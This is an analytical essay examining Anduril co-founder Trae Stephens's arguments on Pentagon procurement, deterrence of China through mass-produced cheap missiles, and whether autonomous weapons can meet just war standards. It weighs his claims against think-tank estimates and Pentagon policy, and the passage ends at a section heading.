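# Trae Stephens on AI weapons and the ethics of military technology

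## Who is Trae Stephens, and what did he want to change about how weapons are bought?

Trae Stephens is an American venture capitalist and a co-founder of Anduril Industries, a California company that makes drones, missiles, surveillance towers and the software that connects them. He is Anduril's executive chairman and a partner at Founders Fund, the investment firm Peter Thiel co-founded. In essays, talks and interviews, he argues that Western armed forces need large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, that these weapons can make war more just, and that engineers have a moral duty to work on such problems. These arguments stem from his complaint that the way the Pentagon pays its suppliers makes weapons slow to arrive and very expensive.

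An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. An example is a drone that circles over a road, picks out a tank and dives on it without anyone's approval. A drone that only steers itself to coordinates chosen by a soldier is not autonomous in this sense. A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack before it happens.

### From Ohio to Anduril

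Stephens grew up in rural Ohio, where his father built wooden roller coasters. In Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, an interview from mid-2026, he recalls a family service trip to the Gaza Strip in eighth grade, which contributed to his ambition to become a foreign correspondent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, in his last year of high school, he chose national security over journalism. Universities showed little interest in him. According to Levy (2024) in *The Military Industrial Complexes Trae Stephens*, he travelled to Washington uninvited, walked into Georgetown's admissions office and persuaded the university to admit him.

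He learned Arabic there, then joined a US intelligence agency that he cannot name as a computational linguist, writing software to process human language. According to The Generalist, he worked on matching Arabic and Persian names, which is hard because one name can be spelled many ways in Latin letters. He told the podcast Building the Base that he had half expected the job to be like James Bond, but he was given a CRT monitor and Windows 98.

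Palantir, a data-analysis company that Thiel co-founded, looked like a way out. Stephens joined before it had any revenue and stayed about six years, ending up in charge of sales. Thiel then hired him at Founders Fund, although Stephens doubts he ever took a finance class. Lazarus (2026) writes in *Anduril's Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout* that Stephens spent three years looking for a defence company worth backing and found none. He also worked on Donald Trump's transition team during those years.

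In 2017 Stephens co-founded the defense company Anduril with Brian Schimpf, Matt Grimm, Joseph Chen and Palmer Luckey, who had created the Oculus virtual-reality headset. Luckey and Stephens had talked for years about a real-life version of Stark Industries, the arms maker in the Iron Man films. Their version would develop its own products and sell them off the shelf. Schimpf, a former director of engineering at Palantir, became chief executive and still holds the job.

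### Who pays when a weapon fails

Most of Stephens's criticism concerns the cost-plus contract, which repays a supplier's costs and adds a fee. A typical programme goes like this:

1. The Pentagon writes a detailed specification of the weapon it wants.
2. Companies write proposals, and the Pentagon chooses one.
3. The winner starts work and bills the government for labour and materials as it goes, often years before a working product exists.
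4. The government repays those costs and adds the fee, commonly about 10 percent.
5. If the work runs late, the government either pays more or cancels and writes off what it has spent.

Taxpayers therefore carry nearly all the risk of development, and the contractor can neither lose nor gain much. In *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, Stephens (2022) sums up the fifth step by quoting the New York city planner Robert Moses: "Once you sink that first stake, they'll never make you pull it up."

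Paying this way makes sense for a machine that no one has built before, because nobody can price it reliably and a firm that guessed wrong on a new bomber could go bankrupt. Stephens partly agrees. In Acquisition Talk's *The next generation of defense primes with Matt Steckman and Trae Stephens* (2023), he accepts that a government which pays for all the research should pay only a thin margin on top. But he objects to the method's effect on suppliers. Officials will happily pay $10 million to a company that can show $9.8 million of labour, he says, but balk at the same price if the company has already written software that does the same job and costs almost nothing to deliver. The podcast's host, Eric Lofgren, who once estimated costs for the Pentagon, describes models that priced a system by its weight or its lines of code. Stephens replied that a brilliant programmer may need a third of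 the lines an average one does.

Anduril decides what to build and pays for the development with its investors' money before offering the Pentagon a finished product, at a price based on its value to the buyer. If the product fails or nobody wants it, the investors take the loss. In return, Stephens wants a bigger margin when a product sells. In 2023 he put the target at 40 to 50 percent, in line with commercial hardware and well below the 80 percent or more that software companies earn.

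Matt Steckman, then Anduril's chief revenue officer, gave the clearest example of why a taxpayer might accept that. Suppose one company offers a system for $100 million at a 50 percent margin, and another offers a competing system for $500 million at a 10 percent margin. Both companies make $50 million, but officials trained to police margins will be drawn to the second system, even though it costs five times as much.

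The example works only if there is a second bidder. Lofgren asked how the Pentagon, which has no profit-and-loss account, can know what a weapon is worth. Stephens answered that it should count the full cost, including labour. An autonomous system at $10 million a year may replace one whose operators cost $100 million. He calls those operators "humans in the loop", meaning paid staff rather than people who approve attacks. Steckman's answer was competition between working prototypes. Yet according to Stephens's 2022 essay, nearly two-thirds of major US weapons contracts attract a single bidder. With one bidder, the buyer has no good way to tell whether a 50 percent margin is a fair return on risk or just a high price.

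Anduril doesn't always carry the risk alone, either. Steckman said in the same conversation that the company was already using pretty much every type of contract, and that it had to if it wanted a part in major programmes. ASDNews (2026) reports a second round of federal money for Anduril's rocket-motor factory in Mississippi. *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play* (Williams, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion, and that the government will own roughly 40 percent of the yard. These are reasonable ways to build a factory quickly, but they are quite different from a start-up risking only its own money.

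### What Palantir taught him

Although Anduril sells hardware, Stephens insists in Sourcery's *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory* that "the core of everything that we do is actually software". The hardware is partly a way to sell that software. At Palantir, he had watched officials react to high software margins with what he calls "moral revulsion". But they knew how to read a bill of materials, the list of parts that go into a machine, and how to judge a mark-up on it, so a company that put its software inside a tower or an aircraft could sell it in a form they knew how to buy.

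Palantir's early revenue grew slowly, and the company eventually had to sue its own customer for a fair chance at a large contract, as the rocket maker SpaceX did. Anduril hired many Palantir veterans and, Stephens says, began "where Palantir was in year ten". He also drew a lesson about reform from Palantir's experience, telling Building the Base that the Pentagon already has all the legal authority it needs to buy well but lacks officials with the knowledge and courage to use it.

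### The 2022 mission document

Anduril set out the case at length in June 2022 in a mission document, also called *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, and Stephens published his essay as the short version. (The phrase is Franklin Roosevelt's, from 1940. A later Anduril paper with a nearly identical title, *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy*, is about factories.)

The document blames Robert McNamara, the former Ford executive who became defence secretary in 1961. According to the extract in Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022), McNamara believed that weapons technology had stabilised and that the Soviet Union was unlikely to produce a technical surprise, so he built a planning and budgeting system for efficiency and predictability. Anduril argues that the system remained in place after this assumption stopped being true. It says companies now wait for specifications,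 compete on the quality of their proposals, spend little of their own money on research, and survive long failures.

Its remedies follow from that. The Pentagon should:

- give prime contracts to software companies;
- test working systems against each other, and have a real order ready for the winner;
- reopen large programmes to competition often;
- let suppliers keep more of the rights to their software, especially on small programmes;
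- shorten the "valley of death", the gap between a successful prototype and a production order, in which start-ups run out of money.

Stephens says defence companies spend 1 to 4 percent of revenue on internal research and development, compared with 10 to 20 percent at big technology firms and 40 percent or more at start-ups. He says the ten largest defence companies take more than 80 percent of the industry's revenue. He also quotes a Pentagon official's 2018 estimate that the United States needed 16 years on average to turn an idea into a working capability, while China needed under seven.

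The low research percentage does not show that the industry "all but stopped innovating", as the essay puts it. Under cost-plus, the government pays for most weapons research through the contract, and that money does not count as the contractors' internal spending, so the percentage only shows who is paying. Stephens's claims about Anduril's own research spending are hard to reconcile with its revenue. He said in 2023 that Anduril put all of its revenue into research, and that in 2021 its research spending came to almost a quarter of the top five contractors' combined total. Those five had sales of more than $250 billion in 2021. Even if they spent only 1 percent of that on research, a quarter of their total would be over $600 million, which is more than Anduril's entire revenue two years later, about $500 million.

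Lofgren liked the document but thought it missed something basic. He wrote that if McNamara's budgeting was the original mistake, then officials need money they can move between projects, and Anduril did not ask for that. The request on software rights also deserves some suspicion, since a government that does not control the code may have to keep going back to the company that does. Anduril's answer is to require open technical standards so that rival products can connect.

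### The primes, Boeing and the F-47

The primes are the few large contractors, such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing, that hold most major US weapons contracts. Stephens calls them "basically just like an index fund for the defense budget". He says they grow at the same rate as the budget and are in effect subsidiaries of the government. Marc Knez of the University of Chicago, who mentions no stake in Anduril, makes a similar point in Chicago Booth Review's *Can Anduril Disrupt the US Defense Industry?* (2026). He says the economics of a large contractor depend completely on cost-plus contracts.

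Stephens's sharpest remarks are about the F-47, the crewed fighter that Boeing is developing for the US Air Force. He told Arena that each plane will cost $500 million and that he cannot imagine a dangerous mission anyone would send a pilot to fly in it. He also said that Boeing got the development contract, which he puts at $20 billion, just after hinting that it might leave the defence business. "Is this a real contract, or is it TARP funding for Boeing?" he asked, referring to the bank bailout of 2008. The figures are his own, and the timing is the only evidence he gives that the contract was a bailout.

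He cites two more Boeing programmes, the late replacement for Air Force One and the Orca robot submarine. They support his view that Boeing's defence arm is in bad shape, but they are poor evidence against cost-plus contracts, because the Air Force One deal is fixed-price and Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on it. Anduril also sells a large robot submarine.

He wants to replace this managed oligopoly with a market that is not quite free. In Building the Base he argues that the government "has to pick winners", and he points to China's backing of a single drone maker, DJI. If dozens of start-ups win small prototype awards and none wins a production order, investors will leave. That seems right, but a government that picks winners will sometimes pick Boeing, in some cases for the reason he suspects, which is that it cannot let a supplier fail. He offers no rule for telling good favouritism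 from bad.

### What Anduril makes

Lattice, Anduril's central software, combines data from cameras, radars, drones and other companies' equipment into one picture of a battlefield, from which operators can direct machines. It grew out of Anduril's first product, the Sentry, an unarmed, solar-powered tower that uses cameras, radar and image recognition to spot movement. US Customs and Border Protection uses Sentries on the border.

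Fury is an uncrewed jet that Anduril is building for an Air Force programme to fly robot aircraft with crewed fighters. Stephens imagines the pilot telling it to "go out and find me the thing and shoot at it". Taken literally, that describes an autonomous weapon, though he also says the aircraft will send back information so the pilot can make decisions. Whether Fury is one depends on who approves the shot.

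Barracuda is a family of low-cost cruise missiles. Anduril also makes loitering munitions, drones that circle while searching for a target and are destroyed when they hit it. The armed version of its small Bolt drone carries a warhead of about three pounds. Garfinkle (2026), in *Inside Anduril*, relays reports that the larger Altius drones crashed, missed or failed because of Russian jamming in Ukraine, and that Ukrainian forces largely stopped using them. Anduril says Ukraine still uses them. Schimpf conceded to Garfinkle that the Altius, designed for launch from aircraft, did not match what Ukraine needed. The case illustrates a risk of the self-funded model, because developing a product without a customer's specification makes it easier to build the wrong thing for a given war.

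### Few winners

Anduril had more than 8,000 employees by May 2026 and expects revenue of $4.3 billion this year. It does not yet make a profit. In October it let staff sell shares at a price that values the company at about $90 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*. The valuation has risen faster than the sales:

| Date | Valuation | Revenue in the previous calendar year | Valuation ÷ revenue |
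|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $14bn | about $0.5bn | 28 |
| June 2025 | $30.5bn | $1bn | 31 |
| May 2026 | $61bn | $2.2bn | 28 |
| October 2026 | $90bn | $2.2bn | 41 |

The sector is still small. *The Buyer Changed* (Wandzilak, 2026) cites a Fortune finding that the 15 most valuable defence start-ups together receive less than 1 percent of Pentagon contract money. In March the Army gave Anduril an agreement worth up to $20 billion over ten years, but that figure is a ceiling, and the agreement includes some 120 existing contracts.

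Stephens made this bet when few others would. "The worst deals are the most competitive deals", he says in 20VC's *Trae Stephens @ Founders Fund*, because a company that every investor wants is already expensive. He adds that a large fund needs one company worth more than $10 billion to make its returns, so most of the others can fail. Defence was a very unfashionable sector in 2017. Google's staff soon forced the company out of a Pentagon AI project, and a former adviser to Anduril recalls in Pirate Wires (2024) that one early backer received a text calling the investment "fascist".

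By his own rule, defence is now a worrying investment. In June 2026 he told Lazarus that mid-stage defence start-ups were selling at 50, 100 or 200 times revenue, while established defence companies trade at 2 to 2.5 times. He said the start-ups' founders have "too much ego" to accept a takeover below their last valuation, so most will hold out until their companies fail. He expects "a couple of new credible players" to survive and considers the rest "noise".

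He is probably right about start-up prices, but it is hard to exempt Anduril from the same criticism. Anduril would be worth about $11 billion at 2.5 times this year's expected revenue. Its investors, like those he criticises, are paying for years of growth that has not happened yet. Anduril also often buys smaller defence firms, so it would benefit if start-ups were cheaper.

Stephens also has a financial interest in the policies he recommends. He owns part of Anduril, and Founders Fund led its 2025 investment round. An unsigned blog post, *The Billionaire Moment* (2025), claims that the round made him a billionaire, though Anduril is private and his exact holding is hard to check. Prime contracts for software companies, stronger rights for suppliers and bigger bets on fewer firms would all bring Anduril money. He has even suggested that officials work more closely with venture capitalists,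 on the grounds that they see hundreds of companies a year and know which are good. His host on Building the Base, the former Navy acquisition chief Hondo Geurts, agreed, but added that the government would have to do it "in an unbiased way".

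## Would large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons deter China?

China is the enemy Stephens has in mind when he complains about how the Pentagon buys weapons. He wants to prevent a war by deterrence, which means making the expected cost of an attack exceed its expected gain. Stephens, in *Tariffs Aren’t Enough*, an essay from April 2025, makes part of the argument, and he adds the rest in the Arena interview a year later. Put together, it goes like this:

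1. The United States owns few missiles, they cost millions of dollars each, and its factories replace them slowly.
2. A long war would therefore empty its stocks.
3. China's leaders can see this, so they may expect to outlast the United States.
4. If American factories could visibly turn out cheap weapons by the thousand, China's leaders would lose that expectation, and with it a reason to attack.

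His shortest version, given to Sourcery, is "The factory is the weapon."

Suppose China's leaders value the conquest of Taiwan at V, put their chance of success at p, and expect losses of C from the war. Attacking makes sense to them only if p × V is greater than C. Missiles already in Japan or the Philippines lower p, because they can hit an invasion fleet in the first days. A factory in Ohio affects this calculation only if China's leaders expect the war to last long enough for new missiles to cross the Pacific, and Stephens doesn't estimate how long a war they expect.

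### What the Iran war used up

Stephens's best evidence is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The best outside check on his figures comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that works from budget documents because the real inventories are secret. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports the counts CSIS made after the first 39 days. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS analysis from May by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, gives the production rates. Patriot and THAAD are interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft, and the Tomahawk is a cruise missile for attacking ground targets.

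| Missile | Stephens's figures | CSIS estimate of use | Output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | about 1,000 fired | over 1,000, about a third of the stock | under 200 |
| Patriot | more than half the stock fired | 1,060–1,430 of 2,330 (45–61%) | about 650 |
| THAAD | over 200 fired, more than half the stock | 190–290 of about 360 (53–81%) | 96 |

His numbers are mostly accurate. He told Arena that Tomahawk output was "a few 100 per year", which is high, and his figure of 685 for Patriots is close. His THAAD claim is now the least accurate. Korte (2026) reports that by July CSIS put the pre-war THAAD stock at 452 and the remainder at 234 to 278, a net fall of 38 to 48 percent. The Patriot count fell as fighting resumed, leaving only about a third of the pre-war stock.

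Cancian and Park expect the stock of THAAD interceptors to recover at the end of 2029 and the Tomahawk stock in late 2030. Congress is willing to pay for replacements, so they see time as the problem rather than money.

Stephens also says that American orders push the Gulf states to the back of the queue for munitions, and he speculates that they may turn to China instead. Cancian and Park support his point about delays. They describe a reshuffle of THAAD deliveries that apparently favoured the United States, and they say 400 Tomahawks due to Japan may arrive late.

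It is harder to show that depleted missile stocks tempt China to go to war. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* concluded in April that the United States had enough missiles for any plausible course of the Iran war, and that the danger lay in future wars. Cancian and Park call the next few years a "window of vulnerability" in the Western Pacific. But they also think deterrence may hold, because China has not fought a war since 1979, did badly in that one, and has watched American forces perform well. If they are right, Chinese planners weigh skill as well as missile counts, and a thin stock matters less than Stephens assumes, though neither side can know what those planners think.

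### Fifty to one

The cost-exchange ratio is the price of a defending weapon divided by the price of what it destroys. Stephens told Arena that American forces were firing $3 million Patriots at $60,000 Shahed-136s, Iranian drones that fly to a target and explode there:

$3,000,000 ÷ $60,000 = 50

Stephens says the defender spends $50 for each dollar the attacker spends. If anything, this understates the gap. Korte gives prices of about $4 million for an interceptor and $50,000 for the weapon it shoots down, a ratio of 80 to 1. Air-defence crews often fire two interceptors at one target, which doubles the ratio.

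The ratio is a poor guide to whether to fire, though, because it leaves out what the drone would have hit. Suppose the drone will do damage D if it gets through, and a $3 million interceptor stops it nine times in ten. Firing is then worth the money whenever 0.9 × D is more than $3 million, which means D is above about $3.3 million. The loss of a barracks full of soldiers would easily exceed that. So would the loss of a THAAD battery's radar, since according to Small Wars Journal the United States has only ever received 13 of these radars. The relative wealth of the two sides matters too. The American economy is dozens of times the size of Iran's, so the United States can spend $50 for every $1 Iran spends for a long while, but it could not do that against China.

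Stephens's point that "the bigger problem is manufacturability" is a much better argument than the dollar ratio. Even a rich country can't buy Patriots that haven't been made yet. An enemy could use up a year's output by sending 650 Shaheds, at a total cost of $39 million, if the defenders fired one Patriot at each.

Even so, drones explain only part of the shortage. Korte reports that American forces and their partners relied heavily on Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles, for which the CSIS analysts he quotes see "no good alternatives". Cheap interceptors would have saved only the Patriots fired at drones, however many there were. Stephens mostly accepts this and wants layered defences, with jamming and low-cost interceptors for simple targets and Patriots kept for the hardest ones. Cancian and Park caution that the alternative counter-drone systems are also expensive.

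### Seven thousand Barracudas

Stephens told Arena that Anduril will make 7,000 Barracuda-500 cruise missiles in 2027, ten times as many as the Patriots or Tomahawks made that year. That ratio is fair, or even low, compared with current output, since 7,000 is about 11 times the 650 Patriots made a year and at least 35 times the Tomahawk rate. But the Barracuda attacks targets on land and at sea and cannot intercept anything, so it could do a Patriot's job of protecting a Gulf air base only by destroying launchers before they fire.

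The Tomahawk is a closer match, but the comparison is still too favourable to Anduril. DTR (2026) gives the surface-launched Barracuda-500M a 45-kilogram warhead and a range of 500 nautical miles. A Tomahawk carries roughly ten times the warhead and flies nearly twice as far, so 7,000 Barracudas equal about 700 Tomahawks by warhead weight. Weight matters most against bunkers, but the number of missiles matters more against radars, trucks and parked aircraft. A large salvo would also make China use interceptors on cheap targets, which would turn the cost advantage of Shahed drones in America's favour. This is the best case for the Barracuda. Its range is a problem, however, because Guam is about 1,500 nautical miles from Taiwan. Ground launchers would have to be somewhere like Japan or the Philippines, with those governments' consent.

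The 7,000 is also a plan. By May, Anduril had secured an agreement for at least 1,000 surface-launched missiles a year for three years, with deliveries starting in the first half of 2027, according to Breaking Defense. Under a second agreement, reached in July, the Pentagon intends to buy up to 8,000 Barracuda-500s a year, Airforce Technology (2026) reports, though it will divide that number among launch variants and their manufacturers. The wider Air Force programme still depends on money from Congress. Cancian and Park caution that, in framework agreements of this kind, capacity is not the same as production.

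Much of the output is supposed to come from Arsenal-1, Anduril's plant near Columbus, Ohio. Press reports tend to describe it as a factory of 5 million square feet, but Stephens told Arena that it will take five or six years to grow to that size from 800,000 square feet, because the company has to recruit and train workers in stages. He said Fury jets would come off the line in the summer of 2026 and Barracudas in the autumn. Production of Roadrunner, a reusable drone that shoots down other aircraft, would move there from California afterwards. Stephens gave no output figure for Roadrunner, which is much closer than the Barracuda to what the Gulf bases lacked.

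The primes are expanding too. Korte reports a seven-year, $58 billion Army deal with Lockheed Martin for Patriots. According to Cancian and Park, Lockheed aims to make 2,000 a year, and Raytheon wants capacity for more than 1,000 Tomahawks. If both succeed, Anduril's lead in numbers would shrink to about 3.5 to one over Patriots and seven to one over Tomahawks, down from ten to one or more. Their success would also show that an established contractor can scale up when it has a large, long-term order.

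In his 2025 essay Stephens repeats a warning from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, that America would run out of munitions in a week of war with China. A factory making 7,000 missiles a year produces about 135 in a week. If Hegseth is right, deterrence depends on the missiles already in place, and the factory matters mainly for stocking them beforehand. A visible build-up is also dangerous, because a Chinese leadership that expected to face a far stronger America in 2030 would have a reason to attack sooner. Stephens doesn't deal with this in the interview or the essay.

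In their book *The Arsenal of Democracy*, Freymann and Halem (2025) support Stephens on the main point. They argue that deterrence depends on how a country produces and deploys weapons at scale, not on technology alone. But an article drawn from the same work, *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), argues that the quickest route to American defeat is through fragile logistics and the fragile network of sensors and communications that finds targets. A large stock of Barracuda missiles would be of little use if American forces could not locate enemy ships or move the missiles within range.

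The argument for cheap weapons could succeed even if the argument for autonomous ones remained unsettled, because little of it depends on autonomy. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates a person has chosen is not an autonomous weapon, and the case for building 7,000 of them rests on price and number. Autonomy matters more for Fury, because Stephens imagines one pilot giving separate missions to as many as 20 robot aircraft, and nobody could do that while steering each by remote control. It also matters wherever jamming cuts the radio link.

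### How well Anduril's weapons work

Large numbers of autonomous weapons will deter China only if the weapons work, or if China believes they do. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported several test failures. More than a dozen drone boats failed during a Navy test off California that used Anduril's Lattice software. A ground test damaged the engine of a Fury. A test of Anvil, a small drone that rams other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. The newspaper also reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using the Altius drones in 2024.

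Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and do not point to fundamental flaws. That is a reasonable answer for the tests, since a company that builds quickly and tests often will break things, and nobody can work out a failure rate without knowing how many tests went well. The problems in Ukraine are more worrying, because an enemy was trying to make the weapons fail, and China would jam them at least as hard as Russia does.

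A force with thousands of missiles can tolerate random failures. If half of 7,000 Barracudas went astray, 3,500 would still arrive. A shared weakness is harder to tolerate, because a jamming method that defeats one missile may defeat all of them. Airforce Technology reports that the Barracuda-500 variants share over 90 percent of their components, which makes sense for manufacturing but is rather risky in a war because the variants may also share weaknesses. When the July agreement was announced, the version carried under an aircraft's wing had not begun ground and flight trials.

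### How Stephens reads China

Stephens thinks China hides its strength. "China is not a provoking nation", he told Arena, and he recommended *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, a 2015 book by the former Pentagon official Michael Pillsbury. Pillsbury argues that China has a secret plan to replace the United States as the leading power by 2049, a century after the Communist victory. Stephens took from the book a fable in which a powerful king summons a vassal ruler every year and asks how the vassal's kingdom is growing. Each year the vassal says that his land is weak and no match for the king's, until he is the stronger one and takes control.

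Scholars received the book poorly. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who works with Chinese sources, argued in "Shaky Foundations", a 2019 article in the journal *Survival*, that the book's evidence does not support its claim of a secret century-long strategy. The fable is also a weak guide. It sounds like a version of the story of Goujian, a fifth-century BC king who served his conqueror humbly and later destroyed him. The historian Paul Cohen traced the modern uses of that story in *Speaking to History* (2009), and they vary widely. Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan, for example, told it to encourage people who hoped to retake the mainland from the Communists.

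The claim that China feigns weakness also has a logical problem, because it would be confirmed whether China looked weak or strong. And China does display its strength, as it did in September 2025 when it paraded new missiles and drones through Beijing in front of foreign leaders. Stephens says in the same interview that China has fully autonomous factories making cruise missiles, so China can't be hiding its strength very well.

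Stephens's deterrence argument doesn't need the fable of China's hundred-year plan. A visible arsenal ought to deter any cautious government, not only a patient rival that waits until it is sure of winning.

He also told Arena that "trade is the only real lever we have against China." He was answering a question about choking off Chinese shipping, so he may not have meant it as a general theory. Taken at face value, the remark seems inconsistent with selling missiles as a deterrent and with his 2025 essay, which ranks automation above "any treaty or tariff". The two positions could be reconciled if trade restrains China now but won't for long, and he does expect Beijing to make itself less dependent on Western buyers. But trade also gives China leverage over America. He conceded to Sourcery that America could not simply bring home the production of many critical components even if labour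 cost the same, and a country that needs its rival's parts will struggle to threaten that rival with a long war.

### Easier wars, matched weapons and faster escalation

In his WIRED interview with Stephens, Levy suggested that cheap weapons without crews might make wars easier to start. Stephens told Sourcery that his goal is to take people out of "dull, dirty, dangerous jobs". That is good for those people, but the fear of losing them is also one reason governments hesitate to go to war. The natural answer is that the weapons would deter a war if they convinced the attacker that it would lose.

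That answer addresses attacks on America or its friends, but not attacks by America. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), Donald Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July because of a shortage of interceptors. Stephens could fairly cite this as proof that weapons stocks shape decisions. It also supports Levy's worry, since full stocks would have removed that reason for calling off the attack.

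In wargames published in 2022, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested how national-security professionals used drones and crewed aircraft. Players were more willing to send drones on risky missions, but they retaliated less when the other side shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. Crewless weapons may therefore make small clashes more common but less dangerous. The wargames involved single surveillance drones, so this finding may not apply to salvoes of thousands of missiles.

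Stephens thinks China is already ahead, so he hardly disputes that rivals will match cheap weapons. His essay says that one automated Chinese plant can make a thousand missiles a day. The footnote cites a post on X, and the claim deserves doubt. If the claim is true, that plant can make in a week what Anduril hopes to make in a year. Tobin (2025) told a congressional commission, more cautiously, that China's manufacturing base positions it to outproduce the United States in a long war. This supports Stephens's alarm, but it also weakens the case for his remedy, because mass production is the contest China is best placed to win.

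A better reply, which Stephens doesn't make, is that equal numbers of weapons need not have equal effects. To take Taiwan, China has to move an army across about 100 miles of open water in large, slow, expensive ships, while the defenders only have to stop it. Cheap missiles therefore help the defenders even if both sides have plenty, though China could use its own against the airfields and ports from which Americans would fight.

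Stephens has the least to say about the objection that autonomous weapons act too fast. If machines on both sides detect and answer attacks in seconds, a mistake can become a battle before any leader hears of it. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its work for the Pentagon, describes a wargame set in East Asia in which fast autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The study also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, because risking lives shows commitment. One wargame proves little, but the second finding directly challenges his case, because sending a robot aircraft that is cheap to replace shows little commitment.

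Stephens thinks America should move faster in an AI arms race. "Patriotism demands we go all-in on robots and AI in manufacturing", he writes in the 2025 essay, and he warns that China will otherwise replace America as the dominant power. He is talking more about factories than weapons, and he proposes no limits that both countries might accept. Neither the essay nor the Arena interview discusses the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. Talking to Sourcery, he brings up what he calls the "freak out" over AI and weapons and answers that the aim is to be as accurate as possible. Accuracy doesn't ensure control, because a missile can hit exactly what its software selected after the people in charge can no longer call it back.

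## Can weapons that choose their own targets make war more just?

Stephens bases his moral case for Anduril's weapons on just war theory, a tradition of moral tests for going to war and for fighting it. He thinks machines can spare soldiers the worst jobs and hit the right target more often, with a person still accountable for each attack. By October 2019 he had published an essay on the subject, *The Ethics of Defense Technology Development: An Investor's Perspective*, which Paradox Podcast's *Trae Stephens — Just warfare in the age of technology* (2019) recommended to listeners. He has since made the argument to the journalist Kara Swisher, in Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023), and to Sourcery.

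### What the theory asks

Stephens, like many others, traces just war theory to Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa who died in 430. Its best-known conditions came later. According to Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War*, Thomas Aquinas set out three in the thirteenth century: a sovereign must authorise the war, the cause must be just, and the intention must be right. The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* (2026) explains that later writers such as Francisco de Vitoria and Hugo Grotius clarified others, including last resort and a reasonable chance of success.

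A just cause is a wrong, usually an attack, that is grave enough to justify war. Two more tests apply to the fighting itself. Discrimination allows deliberate attacks only on combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the likely military gain.

Stephens blurs these tests a little. He told Sourcery that just cause concerns "how good is the information" and whether an action will solve the problem. Those are sensible things to ask before firing, but they have more to do with discrimination and the chance of success. The distinction matters because a better weapon can help with discrimination and proportionality but can't give an army a just cause for invading its neighbour.

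### Safer soldiers, better aim and someone to blame

In 2010, the philosopher Bradley Strawser gave the best-known version of Stephens's argument about "dull, dirty, dangerous" jobs, writing that a commander should not order a soldier to risk death on a task that a machine could do instead. But Strawser was defending remotely piloted drones, and making a drone autonomous doesn't make its crew safer if they already sit thousands of miles away. Autonomy protects soldiers mainly when they would otherwise have to fly a drone from near the front, or when jamming would block remote control and a crewed aircraft would have to do the job.

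Just war theory has never required a fair fight. Some people still find it dishonourable to kill from safety, but that objection is about courage. A former CIA officer writing in Commonweal recalls colleagues who decided that drone operators in Ukraine had not earned the title of "ace" because their kills were too remote.

In arguing for precise weapons, Stephens told Swisher that unguided shells in Ukraine were "pocking farmland" and killing civilians, whereas an Altius lets its operator see the target before striking. He also cited the 2022 American strike in Kabul that killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, with a missile that carries no explosive, and said nobody else was hurt. That strike is a good example of precision, but eleven months earlier, in the same city, an accurate American missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the people watching the drone's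 video had mistaken an aid worker for a bomber. People chose the target in both strikes, so neither is evidence about autonomous weapons.

Stephens told Swisher, "You want a human in the loop on these decisions." He said Anduril's technology keeps an "accountable, responsible party in the loop" whenever a decision could lead to deaths. He reasoned that people make mistakes, but we know how to hold them responsible, and if a machine makes one, "who do you blame for the mistake?"

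Taken literally, this is an argument against autonomous weapons, because nobody approves each of their attacks. An Anduril spokesperson told TechCrunch in 2024 that Stephens didn't mean a person should always make the decision, only that someone is accountable. That is a much weaker requirement, since a general is accountable for what an army does without approving every shot.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

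Stephens has also said, incorrectly, that US rules keep humans in the loop. The Department of Defense first issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

The Pentagon recognises three levels of autonomy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A semi-autonomous weapon roughly matches what academics call a human in the loop. An operator-supervised weapon can attack by itself while someone watches and can stop it, which is closest to a human "on the loop". An autonomous weapon has no human in either role. Breaking Defense reported that when the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous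 weapons came out, a Pentagon official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

It does require weapons to pass realistic tests, and the people who authorise or operate them to follow the law of war. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need. So Stephens would be right if he said that US rules require human accountability.

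Critics object to the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticizes the new version for not clearing up the old one's ambiguities. It also points out that the directive allows the weapons to be sold abroad, which ends the United States' exclusive control of them.

The 2023 standard was still in place in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write it into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the draft adds a requirement for "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but doesn't specify what human judgment would look like. The bill would therefore make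 human accountability a legal requirement without settling whether a human must be in the loop.

### A loitering munition and a flight of Furies

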